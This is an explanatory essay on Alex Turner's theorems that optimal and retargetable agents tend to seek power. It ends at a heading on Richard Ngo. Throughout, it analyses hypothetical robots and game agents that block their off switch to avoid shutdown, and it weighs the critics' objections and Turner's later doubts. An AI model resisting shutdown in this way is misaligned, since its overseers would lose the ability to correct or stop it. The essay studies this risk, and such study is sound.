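"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies the argument to a moment in Pac-Man when going left means a ghost kills the player. The example keeps the rules of the game but ignores its usual score. Each "game over" screen, which shows how the board looked at the end, counts as a separate state that lasts forever. Going left leads to one such screen, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones that have nothing to do with winning at Pac-Man.

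This depends on the screens being different. When Filan asked what would happen if the game always ended on the same screen, Turner answered that average-optimal agents would not necessarily tend to stay alive. Games that end on the same screen all have the same long-run average reward, so an agent that considers only the average doesn't care when the game ends. Turner agreed that this is a poor model of how a smart machine would behave in that situation, and suggested using a discount rate slightly below 1 instead. The same problem arises for a robot that will eventually be off for good whatever it does, because the shutdown theorem doesn't show that it would prefer a later date.

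### The conditions

A reader who wants to apply the shutdown result to a real machine has to accept all of the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Turner and his co-authors point out that most real tasks are only partly observable.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do in complex environments.
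- Rewards depend on the state. Turner told Filan that if a goal can instead assign any value to a whole history of actions and observations, then in deterministic environments every action is optimal for just as many goals as any other, and the tendency disappears.
- The environment has the required symmetry, with an exact copy of the smaller set of options inside the larger one.
- Each rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, even though designers try to choose good ones. Turner and his co-authors accept this, but suspect that reward functions without bad power-seeking incentives may be hard to specify.
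- The agent maximises average reward. If an action is strictly POWER-seeking at γ = 1, it remains so when γ is close enough to 1, but Turner and his co-authors left it to future work to connect the chance of being optimal in the two cases.

In the robot example, suppose "off" is worth 0.99, the workshop 1 and everything else 0. Blocking is then optimal only when γ is above 0.99. Moving the value of "off" closer to 1 raises the threshold further, so no discount rate below 1 is high enough for every reward function.

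The list includes avoiding shutdown. Turner and his co-authors only conjecture that their results extend to hoarding resources at other agents' expense, and they write that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power. In his interview on AXRP, Turner said the paper alone shouldn't much change anyone's view of real-world risk.

### Random ghosts, cycles and steps that an agent can undo

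A persistent critic argued in forum discussions that the theorems apply to far fewer environments than readers would assume. He complained that readers must master about twenty definitions to follow the paper, so most rely on informal summaries such as "agents prefer the action with more options". Those summaries leave out the need for an exact match.

The critic's main example involved chance. If one action kills the agent with probability 0.7515746, and that number appears nowhere among the results of the other action, then no swapping of states can produce a copy of the first action's results among the second's, however many options the second offers. Pac-Man would have the same problem if a ghost always moved at random, because no policy could guarantee any particular final screen. According to the critic, the paper's example works only because the ghosts in the original game move predictably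 whenever they can kill.

He is right about what the theorems require, but whether the conclusion also fails depends on how chance affects the outcomes. Suppose the robot's attempt to block the switch works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it off for good. Its long-run options are now "off" for certain, or a nine-tenths chance of a room and a one-tenth chance of "off". There is no exact copy, so the theorem doesn't apply. But blocking is still better whenever the better room is worth more than "off", as before, and four of the six rearrangements in the earlier table still favour it.

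Now suppose blocking always works, but a coin toss decides whether the robot goes to the workshop or the garden. The robot could still end up in either room, but it no longer chooses which. With rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, four of the six rearrangements now favour shutdown.

Turner told Filan that a small change, such as altering one transition by 0.0001, shouldn't make the theorems useless, and that a slightly weaker conclusion would probably hold. The critic had searched the paper for a warning about randomness and found none. In the latest version, Turner and his co-authors warn that irregular randomness can make the symmetry condition hard to satisfy, and they ask for future work on sets of options that are "almost similar".

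The critic makes a similar point about cycles. A robot that patrols three rooms forever spends a third of its time in each. If one door leads to that patrol and another leads to fifty sealed rooms, where the robot can stay in whichever it chooses, the theorem again doesn't apply, because the fifty rooms contain no copy of the patrol. Yet the patrol can earn a higher average reward than the best of the fifty rooms only if one of its own three has the highest reward of all. The tendency to favour the fifty rooms is therefore very strong, and the limitation here is in the method of proof.

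Reversible actions are a more serious limitation, because with them there may be no tendency to prove. If the robot can step into a hallway and come back, it can still do everything it could do before. An agent that maximises average reward loses nothing by taking the step, whatever its goal. The theorem then applies to where the robot will tend to end up, but not to which way it will go first. Turner and his co-authors warn about this and restrict their claim about actions to choices where the two sets of destinations don't overlap. They think such choices are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions. Shutdown is one example, since the robot can't come back from it, so the shutdown result holds however many of its other moves the robot can undo.

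The critic also objected to the suggestion by Turner and his co-authors that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase at once, because an intact vase leaves more options open, arguing that every reward function that favours an intact vase has a mirror image that favours a broken one. Turner answered that the claim was only about the next step. A robot with an intact vase can still break it later, and most goals may well lead it to do so.

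POWER measures only an agent's own options, and an agent can preserve those while destroying other people's. This weakens a suggestion by one reader of Turner's blog post, who thought the same mathematics could have had a reassuring title because an agent that keeps its options open also avoids irreversible changes. Turner and his co-authors write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

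## What the 2021 theorem leaves out: the size of the gain and the price of power

The 2021 theorem counts reward functions, and one that favours survival slightly adds as much to the count as one that favours it by the largest possible margin. Even when a large majority of reward functions favour survival, the gain from it may therefore be small. The price of power, meaning the most an agent would give up to obtain or keep it, may also be low.

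In the first example, rescaling every reward changed the patient robot's gain but not its behaviour. A proof in Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses the general fact that multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which option is strictly best. Dividing the rewards in every goal by 100 would cut what the robot gains by blocking its off switch from 1.89 units to 0.0189, but it would not change the share of goals that favour survival.

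Shrinking all the rewards by the same factor doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but it can if another reward stays the same size. Suppose the robot's owner adds a bonus of 1 unit for allowing the shutdown. The original robot still blocks the shutdown, because blocking brings 1.89, but the robot with the smaller rewards allows it.

Turner measures the "strength" of power-seeking tendencies by the proportion of parameter settings, such as reward functions, that lead to power-seeking, rather than by how much an agent gains from it. The measure POWER averages the reward per step that an agent can get from a state, so for a very patient agent, the difference in POWER between two states is an average gain. But the theorems use only the sign of that difference.

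### Shutdown against many alternatives

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how differently share and gain can grow. An agent can either shut down for good or settle permanently into one of n other outcomes. Each of the n + 1 outcomes has a reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the outcome it settles into counts.

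Every outcome is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best for one goal in n + 1, and n/(n + 1) of goals favour avoiding it. The best of n + 1 such rewards averages (n + 1)/(n + 2), while the reward for shutdown averages 1/2. An agent that has to shut down therefore gets, on average, (n + 1)/(n + 2) − 1/2 less reward per step than it would from its best outcome.

| Other outcomes (n) | Share avoiding shutdown | Average shortfall per step |
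|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.41 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.49 |

(The shortfall is zero for goals that rate shutdown best. The average gain from avoiding shutdown counts those goals as negative, so it is lower, at n/(n + 1) − 1/2. With one alternative it is exactly zero.)

Going from 9 alternatives to 99 cuts the share of goals that favour shutdown from one in ten to one in a hundred, but raises the shortfall only from 0.41 to 0.49. With a million alternatives, the odds against shutdown would be a million to one, but the shortfall would still be below 0.5, because no outcome is worth more than 1 and shutdown is worth 0.5 on average.

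In his 2019 version, Turner gives a figure of this kind for a small grid world from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. The agent could stay for ever in any of eleven states, one of which he takes to represent shutdown, so 10/11 of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. He adds that more terminal states would bring the fraction even closer to 1. For uniform rewards, the shortfall in this world is 0.42, and more terminal states could not raise it above 0.5.

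### A cost that lasts

So far avoiding shutdown has been free. Now suppose it costs the agent c per step for ever, perhaps because it has to keep defending itself against people who want to switch it off. It will avoid shutdown only if the best alternative, minus c, is still worth more than being off. The share becomes

(1 − c) − (1 − cⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

With nine alternatives to shutdown, avoiding shutdown is still better for 80 per cent of goals if doing so reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1, but for only 40 per cent if the reduction is 0.5. With a reduction of 0.5, the share stays below half however many alternatives there are, because even a perfect outcome, worth 1, leaves the agent with 0.5, and shutdown is worth more than that for half of all goals.

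The formula also gives the share of goals that would make an agent give up an amount c per step to avoid shutdown, since an agent does so exactly when its gain is larger than c. With nine alternatives, 80 per cent of goals would make an agent give up 0.1 per step, but only about 11 per cent would make it give up 0.8.

A penalty for being in either room breaks the symmetry that the proof needs. The proof pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with a partner in which "off" and another outcome have exchanged rewards. Suppose "off" is worth 0.9, the workshop 0.6 and the garden 0.2, and the robot loses 0.5 per step in either room. Shutdown is better than the workshop by 0.9 to 0.1. After the exchange, "off" is worth 0.6 and the workshop 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so shutdown is still better, because the penalty stays with the workshop. Without the penalty, four of the six ways to arrange these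 rewards favour blocking, but with it only two do. A penalty of 0.2 wouldn't change any of the four, because blocking is better by at least 0.3 in each.

You could instead write the penalty for blocking into the reward function, which makes the workshop worth 0.1 and the garden −0.3. The theorem then applies again, and four of the six arrangements of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.3 favour blocking. But two of the six make "off" worth −0.3, as though being switched off carried the penalty. Someone who knows that resisting people is penalised has no reason to give all six arrangements equal weight. The theorem is still true in this case, but it covers a wider set of goals, including ones that penalise being switched off.

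In a later draft, Turner and his co-authors write that their theorems don't show how hard it is in practice to avoid power-seeking by rewarding good behaviour. They suspect that it is hard, and point out that a deactivated agent can't earn any reward for goals people care about, such as cleaning a room, making coffee or creating a vaccine for a deadly virus.

This is a good reason to think that the calculation above may understate the gain. It treats shutdown as no worse, on average, than any other outcome. For an agent rewarded only for making coffee, "off" is worth nothing at all. If shutdown is always worth 0 and the nine alternatives keep their uniform rewards, every goal favours avoiding it, and the average gain is 0.9 per step. Even a lasting cost of 0.5 then leaves 99.8 per cent of goals in favour of survival. (The designers could, of course, give the agent a reward for being off.)

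### The same 99 per cent with different gains

With uniform rewards, the average gain in the example is always the share minus a half, so the share determines the gain. This does not hold for other rewards. An agent that maximises average reward settles into whichever outcome ranks highest, so changing the rewards without changing the ranking of outcomes can change the gain but not the share.

Taking the tenth root of every reward is one such change. A reward of 0.5 becomes 0.93, so nearly all outcomes are almost as good as the best one, as they might be for an agent that is easily satisfied. Raising every reward to the tenth power does the opposite. A reward of 0.5 becomes 0.001, and most outcomes are nearly worthless. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, the results are:

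| Rewards | Share avoiding shutdown | Average shortfall per step | Share at a lasting cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth root of a uniform number | 99% | 0.09 | about 34% |
| Uniform number | 99% | 0.49 | 89% |
| Tenth power of a uniform number | 99% | 0.82 | about 98% |

The 2021 theorem treats all three cases alike. Yet a small lasting penalty for avoiding shutdown would lead most of the easily satisfied agents to accept shutdown, and would hardly affect the picky ones. To predict its effect, you'd have to know how much the agent prefers its best outcome to the others.

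### One-off costs and patience

A one-time loss of reward makes no difference to an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. If blocking the off switch loses the agent 1,000 units, the average loss is 0.001 per step over a million steps, and it shrinks to zero as the steps continue forever. With nine alternatives to shutdown, 90 per cent of goals therefore still favour avoiding it, the same share as if blocking the switch lost nothing. A long and tedious plan doesn't change the result either. In the grid world, Turner concludes that 10/11 of agents would take action to prevent shutdown, "no matter how complex the preventative action". He can say this because he lets the discount rate come as close to 1 as each goal requires.

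At a fixed discount rate, how much the agent gives up to avoid shutdown matters again. Suppose the agent gives up K now and reaches its lasting outcome one step later. A gain of g per step is then worth g × γ/(1 − γ) in total, so avoiding shutdown is worthwhile only if g is larger than K(1 − γ)/γ. A one-off loss of K is therefore equivalent to losing K(1 − γ)/γ at every later step.

Suppose an agent must give up K = 10 in reward, as much as it could earn in ten steps at the highest possible reward, to gain nine alternatives. With γ = 0.9, this is equivalent to a lasting loss of 1.11 per step. No outcome is worth that much, so no agent makes the trade. With γ = 0.99, the equivalent loss is about 0.1 per step, and the trade is worthwhile for 80 per cent of goals. With γ = 0.999, the loss is about 0.01 per step, and the trade is worthwhile for 89 per cent.

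For very patient agents, the price of power therefore depends on whether they give up reward once or at every step. Suppose an agent maximises average reward and gains 0.001 per step by staying on. It would give up any finite amount of reward once to avoid shutdown, but it would not give up 0.002 per step. Similarly, no single finite reward would persuade it to accept shutdown, but a reward of 0.002 for each step it spends switched off would.

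### More POWER for a minority of goals

Shah's trade-school example showed that the option with the most POWER needn't be optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give a numerical example in an appendix. An agent can go north to a state with POWER 3/4 or north-east to a state with POWER 2/3. Each state's reward is drawn from a uniform distribution, and γ approaches 1. Going north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, even though it leads to less POWER.

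A one-step delay is enough to produce these numbers, and Shah's example includes one. Trade school leaves three careers open and has POWER 3/4, while college leaves two open and has POWER 2/3. For two thirds of goals, trade school merely makes you start the right career one step late.

POWER and optimality can rank the two schools differently because the loss from that delay is tiny. If you go to trade school when going straight to college was better, you lose at most one step's reward. If you go straight to college when the third career was best, you lose some reward at every later step, because you can't go back. College is therefore slightly better for two thirds of goals, while trade school is much better for the other third. If you had to choose a school before knowing your goal, trade school would bring about 8 more units of reward on average at γ = 0.99.

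The result also depends on treating γ as just below 1. For an agent that maximised only average reward, the delay wouldn't matter, so going to trade school first would be optimal for every goal.

The example uses uniform rewards, but a proposition in the appendix covers the more general sense of "most". An action can have more POWER than another under most distributions of reward functions without being at least as likely to be optimal under most of them.

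Optimal agents also give up POWER. In a draft, Turner and his co-authors compare an agent to a consumer who earns money to spend it, and describe a policy that seeks as much POWER as possible in one state and as little as possible in the next. They also list a theorem that staying put is maximally POWER-seeking at γ = 1. If the robot could stay at its desk, doing so would keep all its options open, but it would never use any of them. A reward maximiser does this only if staying at the desk gives it the most reward. With any other goal, it eventually commits to a room, and its POWER falls.

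### Steps that the agent can undo

Turner and colleagues also prove some limits on how much POWER can vary. The simplest is that no state has more POWER than the average, over goals, of the best reward anywhere in the environment. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and stay there. With uniform rewards and N states, the maximum is N/(N + 1). A dead end has POWER 1/2, so even complete control of an enormous environment comes to less than twice the POWER of being stuck in one place. (With the picky goals in the table above, a dead end has POWER 0.09 and complete control can come close to 1.)

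Proposition 5.5 sets a much tighter limit for steps that the agent can undo. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

This is because an agent in the worse position can move to the better one and then act as it would have if it had started there. Arriving one step late loses it at most one step's worth of reward. This holds for each goal separately as well as for the average.

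A starting point can be better under a large share of goals even when the average gain from it is small. Suppose a robot can enter any of 50 rooms from a hub, but must then stay in that room for good. It can also move freely between the hub and a workshop next to it, or stay in the workshop. If rewards are uniform and γ is 0.99, the robot does better starting in the hub than in the workshop under about 98 per cent of goals. But starting in the workshop loses it only about half of one step's reward on average, because it can walk into the hub straight away.

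If permanent shutdown replaces the workshop, about 98 per cent of goals still favour the hub. But a robot in the "off" state loses about 0.48 at every step, which adds up to nearly 48 units, so the gain from choosing the hub is about a hundred times larger than before.

A large gain therefore requires a step that the agent can't undo, such as shutdown, or one that takes a long time to undo. Gathering resources might also produce a large gain, even if the agent could give them back. If collecting them takes 50 reversible steps, Proposition 5.5 limits the gain from each step separately, and at γ = 0.99 those limits add up to 0.5. Uniform rewards don't allow a larger difference anyway, so the proposition doesn't really restrict the total gain.

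### One symmetry or a million

The theorem about where average-optimal agents end up needs only one suitable way of swapping states to show that, for at least half of each orbit, the larger set of options is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain the optimum. Turner and colleagues expect more complex environments to have more pronounced incentives, because gaining power can usually be optimal in many ways and forgoing it in only a few, but they couldn't yet prove this. They ask whether the incentive is guaranteed to be more pronounced in an environment where the theorem holds for a million swaps than in one where it holds for a single swap.

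In the worked example, more swaps do go with a larger share of goals for which shutdown is not best. Each alternative to shutdown can be swapped with "off", so a million alternatives give at least a million swaps, and shutdown is best for only about one goal in a million. But the average shortfall is hardly larger than with 99 alternatives.

The number of swaps can also be misleading. Suppose a robot can end up only in "off" or in one room, and passes through 14 corridor squares on the way. The swap between "off" and the room works equally well if some pairs of corridor squares also change places. That gives more than two million swaps, but the robot still has only one alternative to shutdown, and with uniform rewards the share is still 50 per cent. A guarantee would have to depend on how many separate options the swaps reveal. Turner's dissertation later gave a bound on the share.

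## 2021–2022: larger majorities and agents that are not optimal

The blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* (Turner, 2021) introduced a guarantee based on separate options. Roughly, if staying alive lets an agent do n times as many things as dying does, then staying alive is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the formal version and extends the result to agents that don't maximise anything.

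### From a majority to a ratio

"n times as many things" means that the larger set of options contains n separate copies of the smaller one. Each copy must have its own swap, which exchanges it with the smaller set and leaves the other copies alone. The world with 14 corridor squares has more than two million swaps but only one such copy.

Suppose the robot with the off switch can also go to a kitchen, and that it maximises average reward, so the corridor doesn't matter. Give the four final states the rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. One arrangement that favours shutdown has three partners that favour blocking:

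| Arrangement | Off | Workshop | Garden | Kitchen | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Allow shutdown |
| Swap off and workshop | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Block |
| Swap off and garden | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Block |
| Swap off and kitchen | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Block |

There are 24 arrangements, and six give "off" the highest reward. No two of the six share a partner, because we can tell from the room with 0.9 which swap produced a partner, and repeating that swap restores the original. So 18 arrangements, or three quarters, favour blocking, three times as many as favour shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli get the same fraction for a small world from the 2021 paper, where the older theorem guaranteed only half.

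The guaranteed share can be lower than the true share when the larger set doesn't divide evenly into copies of the smaller one. If the robot can be off in either of two places and on in any of five rooms, the rooms contain two copies of the smaller set, with one room left over, so the theorem guarantees 2/3. But if all seven rewards are different, each place is equally likely to have the highest, and the true share is 5/7. Turner conjectured that the bound could be improved to match such cases, and the 2022 paper still lists this as a conjecture.

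A larger ratio also makes it possible to combine results from different situations. If 99 per cent of an orbit favours keeping power in one situation and 99 per cent favours it in another, at least 98 per cent favours it in both. With two majorities of 51 per cent, the overlap could be as small as 2 per cent.

### A million to one, for a thousandth

The word "stronger" in the title of Turner's post refers to the share of reward functions that favor power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli write that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. The gain from survival can still be tiny, as under the 2021 theorem.

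Suppose an agent can shut down or settle into any of a million other outcomes. One outcome is worth 0.901 per step and all the rest, including shutdown, are worth 0.9. If the higher value is moved to each of the million and one outcomes in turn, survival is better in a million cases, but by only 0.001 per step. If the other outcomes are worth 0 instead of 0.9, survival is better in just as many cases, but by 0.901 per step, and a perfect maximiser would give up to that much to survive.

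The ratio depends on how one describes the environment. With two rooms and one "off" state, it is 2 to 1. If the model distinguishes being off in the dark from being off with the light on, and the robot can choose between them, the ratio becomes 2 to 2. Turner notes that splitting every outcome in the same way would leave it at 2 to 1. But a reader of his post pointed out that people may describe the parts of the world they understand in more detail than the rest, which would inflate the count for those parts. Turner agreed, and called his account only the start of a theory.

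Another exchange under the post was about inferring a probability from a share of reward functions. A reader thought the argument treated every outcome as about equally likely to be valuable. Turner replied that he wasn't claiming anything about which reward functions people would actually specify. *From single choice to successive choices*, a post that discusses his results, notes that a particular distribution over reward functions may favour the action with fewer options, and that the theorem describes only the orbit. The post suggests reading the result as a warning that designers who want the other action have to choose a reward function from a small part of the orbit.

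### Moving a choice by changing a parameter

The swapping argument needs much less than an optimal agent. Turner and Tadepalli consider any decision procedure with a parameter θ, which may be a reward function but needn't be. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome in A. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if changing the parameter can move its choice from A to B. More exactly, it is retargetable in n ways if there are n rearrangements that meet three conditions whenever a setting in the orbit makes A more likely than B:

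1. Each rearrangement of that setting makes B more likely than A.
2. The rearranged settings are all among those under consideration.
3. The n rearrangements never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

The theorem is that every orbit then satisfies

|{θ′ : p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′)}| ≥ n × |{θ′ : p(B | θ′) < p(A | θ′)}|.

In other words, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. This follows from the count in the table above. Each setting that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two of these settings share a partner.

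In one of the paper's examples, Pac-Man can run into a ghost, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. His parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. If it is 1, he runs into the ghost, and otherwise he survives. Exchanging 1 with any of the other five numbers turns death into survival, so the parameters that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by 5 to 1. The theorem doesn't apply to a Pac-Man who runs into the ghost whatever his parameter, because he isn't retargetable.

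The number on the die isn't a goal, and no outcome brings any reward, so the agent gains nothing by surviving. Because the theorem still holds, it can't be about how much an agent benefits from survival.

Retargetability also covers the robot whose attempt to block the switch works nine times in ten, which the 2021 theorem couldn't handle. Whenever an optimal robot allows shutdown, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for either room makes it block the switch instead, so the rewards that lead to blocking outnumber those that lead to shutdown by 2 to 1. However, using retargetability requires checking how the procedure responds to each swap, which may be much harder than inspecting a map of the environment.

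### Satisficers and noisy choosers

Turner and Tadepalli show that when B contains n copies of A, the ratio holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This covers agents that draw a few plans at random and take the best, as well as agents that minimise utility. It also covers *satisficers*, which pick at random among the options that are good enough, and noisy choosers, which usually take a better option but sometimes a worse one.

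Suppose a satisficer accepts anything worth at least 3, and the ghost, the cherry and the apple have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If the ghost is worth 0, the satisficer always chooses a fruit. If the ghost is worth 5 or 10, one fruit is also acceptable, so it picks the ghost half the time. Two of the six arrangements favour survival, four are ties, and none favours the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival for this procedure too, but by their own figures it is a third. The theorem still holds, because the number of arrangements that favour survival is at least twice the number that favour the ghost.

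Averaged over the six arrangements, the satisficer survives two thirds of the time. So does any other procedure that always chooses one of the three outcomes based only on their utilities. Over a whole orbit, such a procedure chooses each outcome equally often, and two of the three involve staying alive.

The noisy chooser shows that this has little to do with wanting to survive. It picks an outcome of utility u with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where a higher T means more noise. At T = 1, it picks the ghost 99.3 per cent of the time when the ghost is worth 10, so two of the six arrangements still favour death. At T = 20, it picks the ghost only 42 per cent of the time in those two arrangements, because the two fruits together are more likely than the ghost. The added noise therefore raises the share of arrangements that favour survival from two thirds to 100 per cent, even though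 it makes the agent care less about what it gets.

The reward such an agent will give up for power no longer equals what it gains from power. Suppose the ghost is worth 10 units and surviving carries a penalty of 20, which leaves the fruits worth −15 and −20. A perfect maximiser would never survive, because survival is worth at least 25 units less than the ghost, but at T = 20 this agent still survives about a third of the time.

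These agents choose an outcome and then take the steps needed to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man agent that pressed buttons at random would probably die early. One that picked a random ending and could reach it would usually have to stay alive for a long time first. Both the agent's competence and the range of outcomes it considers are assumptions.

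### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to a more complex environment, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. They ask whether an agent will leave the first room, and they treat leaving as gaining access to more options. Their argument is mathematical, though partly informal, and involves no new training runs.

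The analysis begins with the agent's first move, when it can choose among five actions, including climbing down a ladder. If the parameter assigns a reward to each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest reward, four times as many parameter settings lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to climb down. The same ratio holds for a simple learner that tries the actions 100 times and then sticks with the best one it has found.

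But suppose the agent will die unless it climbs down the ladder, and its rewards depend on where it ends up rather than on which actions it takes. Most reward functions then favour climbing down, because almost everything else in the game lies beyond the ladder. Counting goals about outcomes therefore gives the opposite prediction from counting goals about actions.

In the main analysis, the agent's reward depends only on the screen it sees at step 1,000, and each possible screen can have any reward. The agent can reach far more screens by leaving the first room, since it can then see other rooms and have more combinations of points and items. The ratio is at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Turner and Tadepalli argue that the ratio is large but don't calculate it.

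They then use a more realistic reward, which adds a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet that the agent holds at the end. Only a key is available in the first room. If the agent can end up holding only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, then swapping the key's reward with that item's gives it a reason to leave. That makes the guaranteed ratio 3 to 1. The game and the decision are the same as before, but the guarantee has fallen from a large unspecified number to 3 because the designers can now vary only the four items' rewards.

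Whether a learning algorithm shows the tendency depends on how well it explores. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game in published experiments, so it never reached the first key. Turner and Tadepalli infer that an agent trained with DQN would behave the same way whatever the items were worth, because it would never encounter a reward. Even if a sword outside the room were worth a million points, the agent would not leave or give up anything to get it.

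An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could find the sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if it stays for the key, swapping the key's reward with the sword's will make it leave. They also list an ending in which the agent holds both items. If both rewards are positive, that ending is better than the key alone, so a perfect maximiser would leave without any swap. They expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that is much better at exploring, to be even more retargetable. The exception is a reward function that gives every item zero, because swapping zeros changes nothing and an agent without any reward signal tends to stay where it is.

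From this they speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce power-seeking agents. If so, the share of agents that seek power would grow with an algorithm's ability to find what it is rewarded for. This speculation doesn't cover how much those agents would give up for power.

### Which goals count

The fall from a large ratio to 3 to 1 is one example of a general problem. The theorems rearrange rewards among states, which assumes that any state can have any reward. Designers more often reward a few features, such as points or distance travelled. Turner's post lists this among its qualifications. Most rearrangements of such a reward function may favour power, but it may be impossible to express them in terms of those features.

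The tendency can be stronger when rewards depend only on certain features, such as colour. Suppose a robot can be off in either of two grey places or on in one of three rooms, one blue and two green. If all five locations have different rewards, the highest is in a room in 3/5 of the possible arrangements. If the reward depends only on colour, the share rises to 2/3, because two of the three colours belong to rooms.

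It can disappear when rewards depend on position. Suppose the reward per step is a times the robot's distance east plus b times its distance north, with negative distances for west and south. The robot can be off at (−1, −1) or go to a room at (1, 1) or (2, 2). If a = 3 and b = 1, being off is worth −4 and the rooms are worth 4 and 8, so the robot blocks the switch. If a = −3 and b = −1, being off is worth 4 and the rooms are worth −4 and −8, so the robot allows shutdown. Exchanging a and b changes neither result, because only their sum matters here.

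In every orbit, therefore, either all the goals favour the same side or all are indifferent, and no majority holds across all orbits. Adding 98 rooms further along the same diagonal, up to (100, 100), wouldn't change which goals favour blocking, but it would raise the gain per step from 12 to 404 for the robot with a = 3 and b = 1. In the orbit with a million outcomes, by contrast, extra options increase the share of goals that favour one side but not the gain.

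The result is just as sensitive to how much of the past a goal can take into account. Suppose a robot issues ten commands, each of which is 0 or 1. The first either allows shutdown or blocks it. After blocking, each of the other nine commands sends the robot to the workshop or the garden. After shutdown, they have no effect. If every distinguishable outcome has a different utility, the share of arrangements that favour blocking is:

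| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after blocking | Share favouring blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history, including commands | 512 | 512 | 50% |
| The history of observations | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
| The final state | 1 | 2 | 67% |

The first row shows the tie that Turner described to Filan, which occurs because the robot can value even commands that do nothing. In the second row, the robot cares only about what it observes. All 512 sequences after shutdown look the same to it, so they count as one outcome. In the third row, only the end of each history matters, which also merges most of the histories in which the robot survives.

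The robot and its environment are identical in all three rows. We can't tell from the theorem which row applies to a real machine without evidence about the goals that training or design produces. The tie in the first row also depends on counting the commands the robot issues after it is switched off, even though they have no effect. If shutdown ended the list of commands, there would be one history after shutdown and 512 after blocking, and the share would again be 99.8 per cent.

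## 2022–2024: the authors' reservations and the attempt to cover trained agents

Turner and colleagues warned that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they still expected the main conclusions of their 2021 paper to generalise. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, keep trying to bring learned policies closer to the optimum.

On this view, a trained agent is an optimal agent that makes mistakes, and whether the mistakes matter depends on how much the agent would gain by avoiding shutdown. If we know only that an agent earns within 0.1 per step of the best it could do, the agent may accept shutdown whenever avoiding it would bring less than 0.1 more per step. Allowing this error lowers the share of goals under which the agent must avoid shutdown by exactly as much as a lasting penalty of 0.1 did earlier, so it makes the most difference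 for easily satisfied agents.

By 2022 Turner doubted something more basic, namely that a trained agent is trying to get reward at all.

### Reward as a training signal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) considers an agent that gets reward for picking up trash. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", by which he means that it strengthens whatever routines in the network led up to it, such as recognising trash, going towards it and putting it away. He thinks it is usually wrong to read the reward as a signal to the agent of how good it is to have the trash put away.

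In a typical set-up, the agent acts, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions followed by high reward more likely. The network doesn't need to contain any representation of the reward. After training, the engineers can delete the reward function and the agent will behave as before.

Turner concludes that agents trained in this way won't come to value the reward signal itself as their main goal, and that a reward function isn't best understood as a kind of utility function.

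The second conclusion affects how to read the theorems. Suppose the robot with the off switch never blocked the switch during training. Then no reward strengthened that behaviour, so the 1.89 units that blocking would bring in the first example are a property of the engineers' reward function and are not evidence of what the robot would give up to stay on.

Turner applied this criticism to his own work. When he posted the 2022 paper he wrote with Tadepalli on his website, he said that the mistake was very strong in the 2021 paper and weaker in the new one. He thought the disclaimers he had added to the 2021 paper made it at least passable, but he now considered optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He had more hope for the 2022 paper. Turner and Tadepalli state in its abstract that trained agents need not be even approximately reward-optimal, and their theorem requires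 only that changing a parameter can redirect a choice. Turner thought the paper informative about decision-makers that "care about things", meaning that they choose an action for the number of diamonds or paperclips it leads to. He had still hesitated to share it because he feared it would encourage people to worry about utility maximisers in a subtly mistaken way.

In his 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, where he calls the post practically irrelevant to alignment, he gives the same reason. He complains of its "cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions" and expects the post to harm the intuitions of readers who haven't absorbed his later essay. In a forum discussion he wrote that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. By September 2024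 he was also less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning advanced AI, and thought most of the remaining danger came from misuse.

He rejected the inference that an agent trained on a reward function will do what is optimal under it, but he didn't withdraw any of the proofs.

### The exchange with Richard Ngo

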